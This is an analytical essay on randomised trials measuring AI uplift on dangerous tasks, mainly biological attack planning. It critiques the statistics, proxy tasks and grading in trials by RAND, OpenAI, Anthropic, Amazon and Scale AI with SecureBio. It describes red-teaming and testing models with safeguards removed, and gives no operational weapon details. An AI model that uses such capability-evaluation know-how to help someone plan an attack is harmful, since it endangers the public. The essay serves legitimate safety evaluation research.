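# Randomised trials of AI uplift on dangerous tasks and the role of expert judgment in their design

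## What an uplift trial measures and where expert judgment enters

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures *uplift*, the change that access to an AI system causes in what people can do, compared with a stated alternative. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. One arm gets access to the system, another works without it, and the researchers compare how well each arm performs a task that stands in for a dangerous one. The danger is most often a biological weapon, and the system is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary prose.

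AI companies have tied their safety policies to uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) collects some of these commitments. OpenAI promises to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic promises to identify whether its models "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both promises concern an effect on people, and OpenAI's wording explicitly calls for a comparison with what those people could have done without the model.

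The word "uplift" presupposes an improvement, but the effect can be zero, or negative if the AI misleads people who would have managed with a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore prefers the neutral "treatment effect". In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a study based on interviews with 16 people who have run uplift trials, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "uplift" a misnomer but keep it because the field has settled on it.

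### Why testing the model is not enough

The cheapest way to assess a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers. No user takes part, so inferring from a high score that a user would be capable means assuming that the user knows what to ask, notices wrong answers, can do by hand what the answers describe, and can recover when the first attempt fails. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that biology benchmarks miss hands-on skill and don't show whether novices can elicit a model's knowledge. In their own trial, strong benchmark scores did not carry over to laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also distinguishes uplift in knowledge from uplift in real laboratory work. Benchmarks could also understate uplift, since a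 mediocre model might still help a user who supplies the judgment it lacks.

Two other common methods involve people, but in the wrong role for measuring uplift. In one, specialists rate the model's answers. Google, for example, asked experts to judge its Gemini models' replies to 50 adversarial questions. In the other, red-teaming, testers try to provoke harmful output. Vaccaro and colleagues object that the exercise stops once the harmful text appears, so nobody learns whether a user could act on it, and that red-teamers rarely report what a motivated person could have done with ordinary web search. If the same text is available in a public library, the model may have added very little.

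Comparing people who already use AI with people who don't is a poor way to measure uplift. Early adopters tend to have more technical skill or motivation, and either could explain why they do better. Random assignment makes access to AI independent of these traits. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce.

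### Uplift as a difference between two outcomes

Suppose that each participant either succeeds at the task (scored 1) or fails (scored 0). Every participant *i* has two potential outcomes. Y<sub>i</sub>(1) is the result that person would get with AI access, and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) the result the same person would get with the comparator, which is whatever the group without the AI system may use, such as the internet with AI tools blocked. The effect on that person is

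Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0).

Nobody can observe both halves. Someone who has attempted the task with the AI cannot then attempt it for the first time without it. A trial therefore aims at the average over a population, where E stands for "average of":

uplift = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

Random assignment makes this estimable. The success rate in the AI arm, p<sub>1</sub>, estimates the first term, and the success rate in the comparator arm, p<sub>0</sub>, estimates the second. Researchers can put the two together in either of two ways:

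- risk difference = p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>
- risk ratio = p<sub>1</sub> / p<sub>0</sub>

("Risk" is a leftover from medicine. Here it just means the probability of success.)

The difference and the ratio can give very different impressions of the same data. If AI access raises the success rate from 5% to 10%, the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 2.0. If it raises the rate from 45% to 50%, the difference is still 5 points, or 50 more successes per thousand people, but the ratio is only 1.11. CONSORT, the checklist that medical journals use for reports of randomised trials, therefore calls for both figures whenever the outcome is a yes or a no (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*).

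Vaccaro and colleagues choose the ratio as their main measure, partly because it has no units and so seems comparable across tasks, but its maximum depends on how often the comparator arm succeeds. If half of that arm succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 2. Their example of an effect large enough to worry about is a ratio of 5, which no trial can reach if more than 20% of the comparator arm succeeds, however helpful the AI. When the outcome is a rubric score, the ratio also depends on where the graders set zero. A rise from 10 points to 20 is a ratio of 2, but if everyone were given ten extra points, the same improvement would be a rise from 20 to 30, a ratio of 1.5.

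If nobody in the comparator arm succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the AI has made a previously impossible act possible. That is reasonable if the true success rate in the comparator arm is zero, but observing no successes in a small trial is weak evidence of that. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a comparator arm of 20 would still contain no successes about 36% of the time.

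An average can also hide large gains by a few participants when most gain nothing, and those few are the concern with misuse. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), states and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, but even a modest gain for them could matter more in absolute terms. A ratio measured on students is little help in estimating how much such groups would gain or how much that gain would matter.

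### What must hold for the comparison to work

Random assignment does not by itself make the gap between the arms equal to the uplift. Three further assumptions are needed.

"AI access" has to be one well-defined treatment, but providers sometimes update commercial models without notice, so two participants in the same arm may have used different systems. Paskov and colleagues point out that the comparison may remain fair if an update reaches everyone at once, though the result then applies to a changing product rather than a particular model.

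Participants must not influence one another's results. If someone in the AI arm passes useful notes to someone in the comparator arm, the measured difference between the arms shrinks. A related problem is contamination, where members of the comparator arm use the kind of help the trial withholds from them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI, warns that they can often do so "after hours" with commercial tools available at home. Suppose AI access raises the success rate from 10% to 30%. If a quarter of the comparator arm gets the full benefit of AI, that arm succeeds 15% of the time, and the trial reports a difference of 15 points instead of 20 and a ratio of 2 instead of 3.

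The researchers must also measure the outcome the same way in both arms, with the same task, amount of time and scoring rules. This is hard for written work because language models produce fluent prose, so a grader who rewards polish will favour the AI arm even without knowing which arm a text came from.

The *estimand* is the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists its five parts: the population, the treatments, the endpoint (the outcome), the summary measure, and the handling of "intercurrent events", which are events during the trial that disturb the result, such as participants dropping out. The framework comes from a 2019 guideline, E9(R1), by ICH, an international council that sets standards for drug trials. If a trial counts dropouts as failures, it estimates the effect of offering AI to people who may give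 up. If it leaves them out, it compares only the people who persisted, and those who persist with an AI may differ from those who persist without one.

*Blinding* means keeping people from knowing who is in which arm. Participants will almost certainly notice that they are using a chatbot, so their expectations can affect the result, but researchers can blind the graders and analysts. *Pre-registration* means filing the trial's written plan (the protocol) before data collection, so that nobody can quietly change the primary outcome after seeing which one looks best. *Power* is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists, so finding no effect in a low-power trial is weak evidence that there is none.

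### Why the task is always a stand-in

Policymakers care about whether someone could carry out an attack. Researchers can't ethically test this by asking participants to build a biological weapon, because the trial would create the harm it was meant to assess. The people of greatest concern also won't volunteer. Researchers therefore recruit students or professionals to stand in for attackers and give them a proxy task, a safe one that experts think requires similar skills.

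A proxy's quality depends on a relationship that nobody can observe directly. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more systematic way to judge it. In their example scheme, each task gets a score on each of 18 dimensions, such as the expertise it demands and the time it takes, and a formula uses these scores to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers then test whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks.

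The proposal would usefully put expert opinion about tasks into a form that others could inspect and dispute, but it would still depend on that opinion, because experts would rate the dimensions. The numbers in the worked example are only illustrative. The proposal is also inconsistent about how strong the evidence must be. The main text suggests that the proxy should explain at least 25% of the variation in performance on related tasks, but in the appendix a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which amounts to about 6%. The larger problem is that the check requires measured uplift on both tasks in each pair. Researchers can measure uplift on two safe tasks but not on the dangerous one, so applying the results to the dangerous task remains an extrapolation.

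### The decisions that fall to experts

Someone has to choose the proxy and make many other design decisions before the first participant arrives. Eight decisions affect the result most. The table distinguishes between what the experts could in principle learn from evidence and what they could not.

| Decision | What data could check | What data could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario: who acts, to what end, by what route | Whether a proposed route is technically feasible, within safe limits | What real groups intend and possess; which harms deserve priority |
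| Participants | Whether results change with training or with practice in using AI | How closely volunteers resemble a determined attacker |
| Comparator | Which tools people ordinarily use today | Which alternative is the right one for the policy decision |
| Proxy task | Whether it predicts performance on other safe tasks | Whether it predicts performance on the dangerous task |
| Success threshold | How often novices and trained people reach it | How much competence is too much |
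| Scoring | Whether independent graders agree | Whether the rubric rewards what would matter in an attack |
| Expected effect size | What pilots and earlier trials found | The smallest uplift worth worrying about |
| Reading of the result | Whether the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses | How much caution the remaining uncertainty calls for |

The middle column lists work that researchers could do but often have not done. Measuring agreement between graders is the easiest item. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends setting a minimum level of agreement in advance and testing the rubric in a pilot. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however, because two graders with the same training may make the same mistake.

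Some of the entries on the right are value judgments, and they affect how many participants a trial needs. Suppose 5% of the comparator arm succeeds at a task, and the researchers want 95% power at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. By the standard approximation, a trial designed to detect a fivefold increase, to 25%, needs roughly 77 people per arm. If the experts decide that a doubling, to 10%, would be dangerous, the trial needs about 715 per arm. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, from biology to software engineering, had a median total of 110 participants.

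Researchers disagree about the acceptable false-alarm rate. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm, so they keep the 5% rate, ask for 95% power, and want only lenient corrections when a trial tests several outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines* sets the rate at 0.5% for new causal claims, on the ground that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. In the trial with 77 people per arm, this stricter rate cuts power from 95% to about 79%, so the trial would miss a fivefold increase about one time in five instead of one time in twenty. For catastrophic misuse, Vaccaro and colleagues' ranking of the two errors seems better. However, data cannot determine how many false alarms are as bad as one missed danger. A trial report that gives the full estimate with its uncertainty at least lets readers weigh the two errors for themselves.

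Some of the knowledge relevant to the threat scenario is secret. Intelligence services may know things about real groups that trial designers do not, and designers who do know may be unable to publish their reasons. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described threat models that were often under-specified. One said that a trial has to narrow the possible routes to harm in order to study anything, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Outsiders who cannot see why the designers picked that route cannot tell how much the result should reassure them. Security and commercial secrecy also prevent some trials from being published, and the interviewees expected three of the 16 studies to remain unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes run a restricted registry, where independent reviewers would examine a protocol before data collection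 without making it public. This would open the secret part of the reasoning to some outside criticism, but only from reviewers with access.

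## Trials in which experts score written plans

In many uplift trials, the proxy task is a piece of writing. Participants draft a plan for an attack or answer questions about its stages, and specialists score the text. Nobody carries out any part of the plan, so the outcome is a set of opinions about whether it would work. Expert judgment helps shape every uplift trial, but in this design it is also used to measure the outcome. Different graders, or different instructions to the same graders, can change the result even if participants write the same text.

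### Two early trials that found no significant gain

RAND, a US research institute, and OpenAI each published a trial of this kind in January 2024. Both trials tested models that are now long out of date.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, divided 45 researchers into 15 cells of three. Each cell played the role of a group planning a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Twelve cells made up the main comparison. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a language model (LLM A), and one had the internet and a different model (LLM B). The other three cells had unusual mixes of skills. Each had a model but no internet-only counterpart, so their scores cannot be used to measure uplift.

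OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports on a trial of 100 people who worked alone. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned half the participants to use the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, based each question on a different agent so that no participant would learn a complete route to any weapon.

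| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Internet, without the dark web or printed sources | Internet, with generative AI banned |
| Time allowed | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours per person | One session of up to five hours |
| Scale | 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility, combined into a "viability" score | 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation |
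| Graders | Eight: four for biology, four for security | One expert, with a second to confirm the marks and an AI grader as a further check |
| Blinding of graders | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Statistical test | t-test on the difference in means | One-sided t-tests, corrected for multiple comparisons |
| Result | Plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower (p = 0.64) | Accuracy 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 for students, neither significant |

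A p-value of 0.64 means that, if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not assist with planning a biological attack, which is a firmer conclusion than their data support. They compared four scores with eight, and estimated that the test could detect a change of about one point. Detecting a change of 0.22 would have taken ten times as many cells. Their published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better. The average internet-only plan scored 3.52, so the trial could not rule out an improvement of nearly a quarter.

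Safety refusals also limited what RAND could learn. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users fell back on ordinary searching. Because the trial tested the models with their safeguards on, it provides little evidence of what they could have contributed without them. OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, but gave its students the standard version. The experts gained more than the students, and the difference in models could explain this as easily as the difference in the participants' training.

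OpenAI's verdict of "not significant" depended heavily on how many comparisons it made. Five measures on five questions in two cohorts make 50 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons, so correcting for all 50 would require a p-value below 0.001. With 25 people per arm, an effect would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large, for a test that strict to have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and so made no correction. Naming total accuracy as the primary outcome in advance would therefore have reversed the verdict on the same data. OpenAI interpreted the results as a sign that GPT-4 might help experts find dangerous information and, like Vaccaro and colleagues, considered a missed danger worse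 than a false alarm.

Walsh (2024) advised readers to treat both reports less as definitive findings than as help in designing better studies. That seems right. RAND later returned to the question with *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They relied on examples of the help that models gave, which do not show how far the same user would have got without a model.

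### Planning trials at Anthropic and Amazon

Anthropic ran a three-arm trial in 2024 and has used planning trials since. In the 2025 version, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

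The average score of people with Claude Opus 4 was 2.53 times that of the comparator arm, and the average score of people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70 times as high. Anthropic compared these ratios with limits it had derived from threat modelling, an analysis of the casualties and the economic and social damage that more capable attackers might cause. It regarded a ratio of 5 or more as a significant additional risk and 2.8 or less as acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was below the lower limit, but Anthropic still released it with stricter safeguards than Sonnet 4.

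The ratio of average marks between groups is weak evidence of how much a model increases risk. A threat model requires an estimate of how many more people could carry out an attack, which average marks don't provide. Suppose a usable plan needs 90 marks out of 100. If the average rises from 20 to 50 and nobody in either group reaches 90, the ratio is 2.5 but the number of usable plans is zero in both groups. Anthropic said that in an earlier trial with novices, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. With 8 to 10 people per group, one or two unusually able participants can also change the average substantially.

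For later models Anthropic recruited biologists with PhDs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document for Claude Opus 4.5, describes a trial in which such experts scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task with the model as without it. In a 2026 trial of 33 biologists for Claude Mythos Preview, those who had a model scored 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

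That 2026 result gives a ratio of 1.73, lower than the 2.53 for Opus 4, but the comparator arm was already at 37%, which capped the ratio at about 2.7. No model could have exceeded 2.8 in that trial, let alone reached 5. A developer that applied the same ratio threshold to participants of every skill level would therefore make it hardest to reach for the most skilled users, who start closest to a working plan. The gap of 27 percentage points between the arms is more informative here.

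In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no comparable trial by six other developers, including OpenAI, whose 2024 study it evidently did not count. Amazon followed with a much larger trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In it, 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. One group planned for a day without the model being tested, then revised their plans with it on another day. Another group planned only without the model, and the remaining participants had it from the start. The researchers balanced the groups by earlier experience with language models, but they do not mention random assignment in the main text.

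The arrangement let Amazon estimate two effects. "Generative" uplift is the gain from writing a plan with the model from scratch, and "revisionist" uplift is the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan. Amazon counted the uplift in a domain as material only if both effects were statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards for that domain and reported that the model no longer met the standard when retested.

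The revisionist estimate has a serious flaw, because nobody revised a plan without the model. People usually improve a draft when they get a second day to work on it, so Gupta and colleagues could not separate the effect of extra time from the effect of the model. The overall verdict also requires generative uplift, so extra time alone could not produce a positive finding. But under this requirement, a model could greatly help people repair plans and still pass if it did little for people starting from nothing. The chemical results partly fit this pattern, since the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans but the experts found no gain in the science.

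### Rubric weights can reverse a ranking

A rubric has to combine several qualities into one score, and reasonable people can disagree about how. Mouton and colleagues scored biological and operational feasibility separately, then took the geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together). This penalises a plan that is strong on one measure and very weak on the other, whereas an ordinary average would let the strength make up for the weakness.

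Two RAND cells that worked on the same scenario show how much this can matter. The right-hand column uses an alternative rubric, an ordinary average weighted 25% on biology and 75% on operations.

| Plan | Biological score | Operational score | RAND's geometric mean | Alternative rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4.25 | 3.00 | 3.57 | 3.31 |
| Internet and LLM A | 1.25 | 4.50 | 2.37 | 3.69 |

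The plan written with AI scores 1.20 points worse under RAND's rubric but 0.38 points better under the alternative. The alternative is defensible if the attackers could hire the scientific skill they lack, because their own competence would then matter mainly for operations. If they can't, RAND's rubric is clearly better, because a plan whose biology doesn't work will fail however skilled the attackers are at operations. The choice of rubric therefore depends on the threat scenario, and more careful marking can't settle it.

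The weights given to biology and operations also affect RAND's overall finding. Across the 12 main cells, plans written with AI scored 0.75 points lower on biology and 0.31 points higher on operations, though neither difference was statistically significant. In an ordinary weighted average, plans written with AI score higher overall only if biology gets less than about 29% of the weight.

### Agreement between graders

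When a single specialist scores a plan, the mark reflects both the plan's quality and the specialist's own leanings. Averaging several graders helps if they err independently. Let V be how much the plans truly vary in quality and E the variance of one grader's error. With *k* independent graders, the share of the variation in average marks that reflects real quality is

reliability = V / (V + E/k).

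If V and E are equal, one grader gives a reliability of 0.5 and four graders give 0.8. To detect the same effect with the same power, a trial needs 1/reliability times as many participants as it would with perfect marking, which is twice as many with one grader and 1.25 times as many with four. Adding graders can therefore be cheaper than adding participants, especially where each participant works for weeks.

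The graders in these trials were only partly independent. RAND used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts score separately, hear one another's reasons and then score again. The adjudicator with the lowest score for a plan spoke first, followed by the one with the highest. Mouton and colleagues reported broad initial agreement and modest changes after discussion, but scores fell by over half a point on average, more than twice the difference they measured between the arms. Discussion can correct an oversight when one expert spots a flaw the others missed, but it can also pull everyone towards the most confident speaker, so agreement afterwards is poor evidence that the score is right. The report does not mention blinding, which matters because four of the eight adjudicators came from RAND and Gryphon Scientific, the organisations that had also supplied all 45 participants.

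The scoring procedure can change how cells rank. One of RAND's extra cells earned the highest score of all 15, 5.24, but it finished late, so only four experts assessed its plan, and they never held the formal discussion. If its score had fallen by half a point, the average drop for the other cells, it would have ranked below the best main cell, which scored 5.11.

In OpenAI's trial, the second expert confirmed the first expert's marks. This can catch slips, but an expert who is checking a mark is probably more likely to settle on it than one who scores the plan independently. Amazon's scoring procedure was better. At least two technical and two operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model, and Gupta and colleagues brought in another expert when scores differed by 3 points or more on an 11-point scale. Two experts' scores could still differ by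 2 points without a review, although a gain of 1 point counted as material. Such disagreements largely average out across a hundred or so plans, but they matter more when judging whether one particular plan is dangerous.

### Scales, cut-offs and fluent prose

Graders need a scale on which a higher number always means a better plan. On RAND's scale, a 6 described a plan with only minor flaws that needed "minimal adjustment", while a 7 described one that needed "moderate adaptation", which sounds worse. No plan scored that high, so the ambiguity probably did little harm in 2024, but plans made with stronger models would reach that part of the scale. A scale also leaves little room to measure improvement if many people in the comparator arm already score close to full marks. OpenAI had the reverse problem with its innovation scores, which were low in both arms, perhaps because participants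 could answer the questions with well-known methods.

Evaluators also have to judge how dangerous an average score is, usually by setting a cut-off. On OpenAI's accuracy scale, only a 10 meant that the participant had successfully completed the task, but OpenAI treated 8 as the level of concern and counted how many people reached it. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every question, though the differences were again not significant. Cut-offs of 9 or 10 were almost uninformative because very few people scored that high on most questions. Setting the cut-off below full success fits the advice of Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), who recommend in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that thresholds include a margin of safety for uncertain estimates. Someone still has to decide how wide that margin should be. OpenAI's experts gained 0.88 points, just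 short of the 0.9 required if Amazon's rule that a gain must cover 10% of the scale were applied to OpenAI's.

The rule for adding up marks can matter as much as the cut-off. In OpenAI's rubric, a participant who missed an early step earned nothing for later steps in the same section, because missing that step would have stopped the work. Marks therefore track a plan's workability more closely than they would under a checklist. They are also less stable, because one omission can cancel the marks for several correct answers. If an AI system mainly reminds people of basic steps they would have forgotten, such a rubric will show a large gain from a small amount of help.

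Blinding doesn't stop graders from rewarding polished writing, and it may fail altogether if experienced readers recognise AI-written text by its style. OpenAI noticed that participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant detail, and warned that their higher completeness scores might partly reflect how much they wrote down. Someone using a search engine may find and understand a detail but leave it out, while a chatbot may include it without being asked. In that case, the AI group would score higher for writing more complete answers without being more capable in a laboratory.

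The bias may not always favour AI. Specialists can spot an invented fact that a novice would copy, and some of RAND's teams complained of the time they spent checking a model's claims. Researchers could measure the effect of style fairly easily by asking graders to guess which arm each plan came from, or by having an editor rewrite every plan in the same format before grading. A more direct check would be to include a few polished plans with a known fatal flaw and see what marks they get.

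### What a written plan can stand in for

The strongest reason to use written plans is that they can cover steps no laboratory is allowed to test, such as acquiring a dangerous pathogen or rehearsing its release. A plan also shows whether someone can fit the stages together, which separate laboratory exercises may miss. RAND could assess this because each cell in its trial wrote a complete plan. OpenAI could not, because it spread its questions over different biological agents, but this was a reasonable way to avoid teaching 100 people a whole route. Written plans also let Amazon compare four kinds of weapon in one study and identify which parts of the plans a model improved.

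Obstacles other than planning may stop most attackers. OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected, and inferred from the rarity of bioterrorism that other obstacles, such as lack of laboratory access or practical skill, probably matter more. If so, a trial could measure a real improvement in planning that barely changes the number of people able to carry out an attack. A trial could also understate the risk, because graders read a plan once, as it stands, while a real group could attempt a step, see it fail and go back to the AI for help.

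Researchers cannot check the grades against real outcomes to find out which error is larger. Gupta and colleagues concede that their experts' estimates of the chance of success are projections, and they compared them with how often known real attempts had succeeded. That comparison gives a rough sense of proportion, but few attacks are on record. Mouton and colleagues cite a database with 36 biological attacks among more than 209,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, with a median death toll of zero. Comparing an expert's "7% likely" with a past frequency also assumes that the expert's percentages are accurate, which is in doubt.

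Researchers could at least test graders on harmless work. People would write protocols for ordinary laboratory tasks, the graders would predict which protocols would succeed, and technicians would try them. Graders who predicted badly would deserve little trust when scoring attack plans. Good predictions would be only modestly reassuring, because specialists learn from seeing experiments fail, and they have had far fewer chances to learn about steps that no laboratory may test.

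## Trials scored against answers that experts wrote

If a trial's questions have an answer key, experts don't need to grade the plans. Each response is scored against the key, so polished writing doesn't raise the score, and nobody can change the standard after seeing the participants' work. Experts still decide what counts as correct, but they do so when they write the questions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the main biological study of this kind. It comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, and SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity group, with researchers at Oxford and Berkeley. The study compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of tasks, all on a computer. Six sets consisted of questions,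 for example about why a virology experiment had failed. The other two were longer exercises in coding and design, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest, including two for reading. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

### How the researchers assigned participants

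Ten people from largely non-technical backgrounds, such as English and film, answered the questions over two months. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the long exercises, usually one each. The researchers randomly assigned only the 47. The ten alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it, so their part of the study is a controlled comparison but not a randomised trial.

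Alternating between conditions compares each participant with themselves, so a generally able one can't tilt the result. But the ten participants always knew which condition came next, and they picked their own tasks from a shared list. Code names for the task sets and a rule to work on whichever set had the fewest answers limited how much they could exploit this.

Effort is a bigger worry. Zhang and colleagues paid these participants by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, and argue that this left them little reason to use AI when they weren't supposed to. It also left them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had only a search engine, and they could stop when they felt they had stopped making progress. After each task without AI, a form prompted them to describe the obstacles that AI might have helped them overcome. People who answer that question dozens of times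 may come to expect to do badly without AI. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from participants trying less hard when they didn't have AI.

The researchers also relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds to decide who was a novice. In one published note, written after a task without AI, a participant mentions their past laboratory work.

### What the figure of 4.16 means

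Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets. After statistical adjustment, their overall accuracy was just over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices without AI, so they were about 3.5 times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and a ratio of odds is always further from 1 than the ratio of the probabilities. If accuracy without AI was exactly 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27% with AI.

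The gain is large on either measure, but the distinction matters when comparing studies. Anthropic's limits of 2.8 and 5, for instance, apply to ratios of average scores. Odds ratios also grow much faster than score ratios when success is common. On one coding exercise, the average score was 0.167 without AI and 0.778 with it, so the score ratio was 4.7 but the odds ratio was 17.5.

### Some 400 answers from ten people

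The published allocation implies roughly 400 answers to the questions, or about 40 from each of the ten participants. Treating these as 400 independent observations would make the result look much more certain than it is, because one person's answers all reflect that person's reading skill, patience and way of using AI. A suitable statistical model separates these influences:

score = μ + u + s + v + ε

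Here μ is the average for the task set, with or without AI, and u is how much better or worse than average the participant is in general. s applies only when the participant has AI, and is how much more or less AI helps that person than it helps the average participant. v is how easy the question is, and ε is leftover noise. Zhang and colleagues specify a model like this for analysing participants' written notes, but do not say which model produced the 4.16.

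Since each of the ten worked both with and without AI, u largely cancels out of the comparison, but s does not. Suppose AI adds 12 percentage points to accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people. With ten people, the standard error can't fall below 10/√10, or 3.2 points, however many questions each person answers. A 95% interval would then extend at least 7 points either side of the estimate. Recruiting 40 more people would reduce that minimum to about 3 points.

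The main finding probably holds, because an effect this large could withstand considerable extra uncertainty. But ten people are too few to show how widely the benefit varies.

The long exercises had few answers per person and few people, about 15 per exercise. If the coding exercise above was scored pass or fail, its averages are consistent with seven successes among nine people with AI and one among six without. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.04 for that split. One more success in the group without AI would have made the difference non-significant.

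Zhang and colleagues also state that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. The percentages in that analysis fit a total of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the analysis evidently counted something other than people, perhaps each person's work on each task set. An AI annotator produced the figure by looking for complaints in participants' notes, so someone who struggled with refusals but didn't write about it would count as having had no difficulty.

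### Answer keys and expert baselines

SecureBio created at least two of the eight task sets, and several of its staff are co-authors of the study. The researchers who collected the data couldn't see the answers to the unpublished questions, so they couldn't coach anyone on them, but this doesn't show that the answers are right. If a model has learned from the same papers as the experts, it may repeat their mistakes and be marked correct.

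Outsiders cannot always check the questions either. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes one of SecureBio's sets, withholds the prompt for the most sensitive of its three tasks. That is sensible, but it means outsiders have to rely on the task writers' judgment of its quality. In the trial, both arms scored zero on this task, so it provided no evidence about uplift.

The scoring rule also affects the size of the gain. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, each question lists several statements, and a participant must identify every correct one to score. Novices scored 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it, while experts scored 0.222. Suppose each question has seven statements and people judge each one independently. Novices would then have judged about 65% of statements correctly without AI and 83% with it, and experts 81%. AI multiplied novices' accuracy on whole questions by 5.4, but it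 would have multiplied their accuracy on statements by only 1.3, and novices with AI would have led the experts by two or three percentage points. People with AI still did better throughout when Zhang and colleagues used a measure that gives partial credit, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the rule. An all-or-nothing rule is reasonable if a single mistake would ruin the experiment, and experts are again needed to judge whether it would.

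Four of the question sets had an expert baseline, the score that specialists got on the same questions, and novices with AI beat it on three. On questions about practical work with human pathogens, the novices scored 0.413 against the experts' 0.310, but on molecular biology the experts stayed ahead, with 0.325 against 0.253. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or consult colleagues, while novices had up to 90 minutes. The study therefore shows that novices with AI can outscore specialists who have less time and no AI. Researchers would need to give both groups the same time to find out whether AI makes up for missing expertise. They would also need to give the specialists AI to find out whether specialists keep an advantage in practice.

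"Expert" can also mean someone with fairly modest experience. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* says the experts for ABC-Bench were biologists with PhDs, at least one year of molecular biology and two years of coding. Someone could meet these requirements without having worked with a virus. *ABC-Bench* reports that all the AI agents tested on it beat the median member of this group.

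### When everyone receives the key paper

The 13-hour virology exercise was the only task set on which AI did not help. People without AI averaged 0.582 and people with it averaged 0.534, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the published paper describing the task's underlying method. They suspect that this removed much of the work that AI could have done, because participants only had to read the right source instead of searching for it. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, gives the same explanation.

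This explanation is plausible because the models consistently found suitable literature when they worked alone without the paper. But the researchers did not test it, and with 15 participants they could easily have missed a real effect. They could test it by randomly assigning both the paper and the AI, which would produce four arms. If AI helped people without the paper much more than people with it, the AI's main benefit would be in finding the source.

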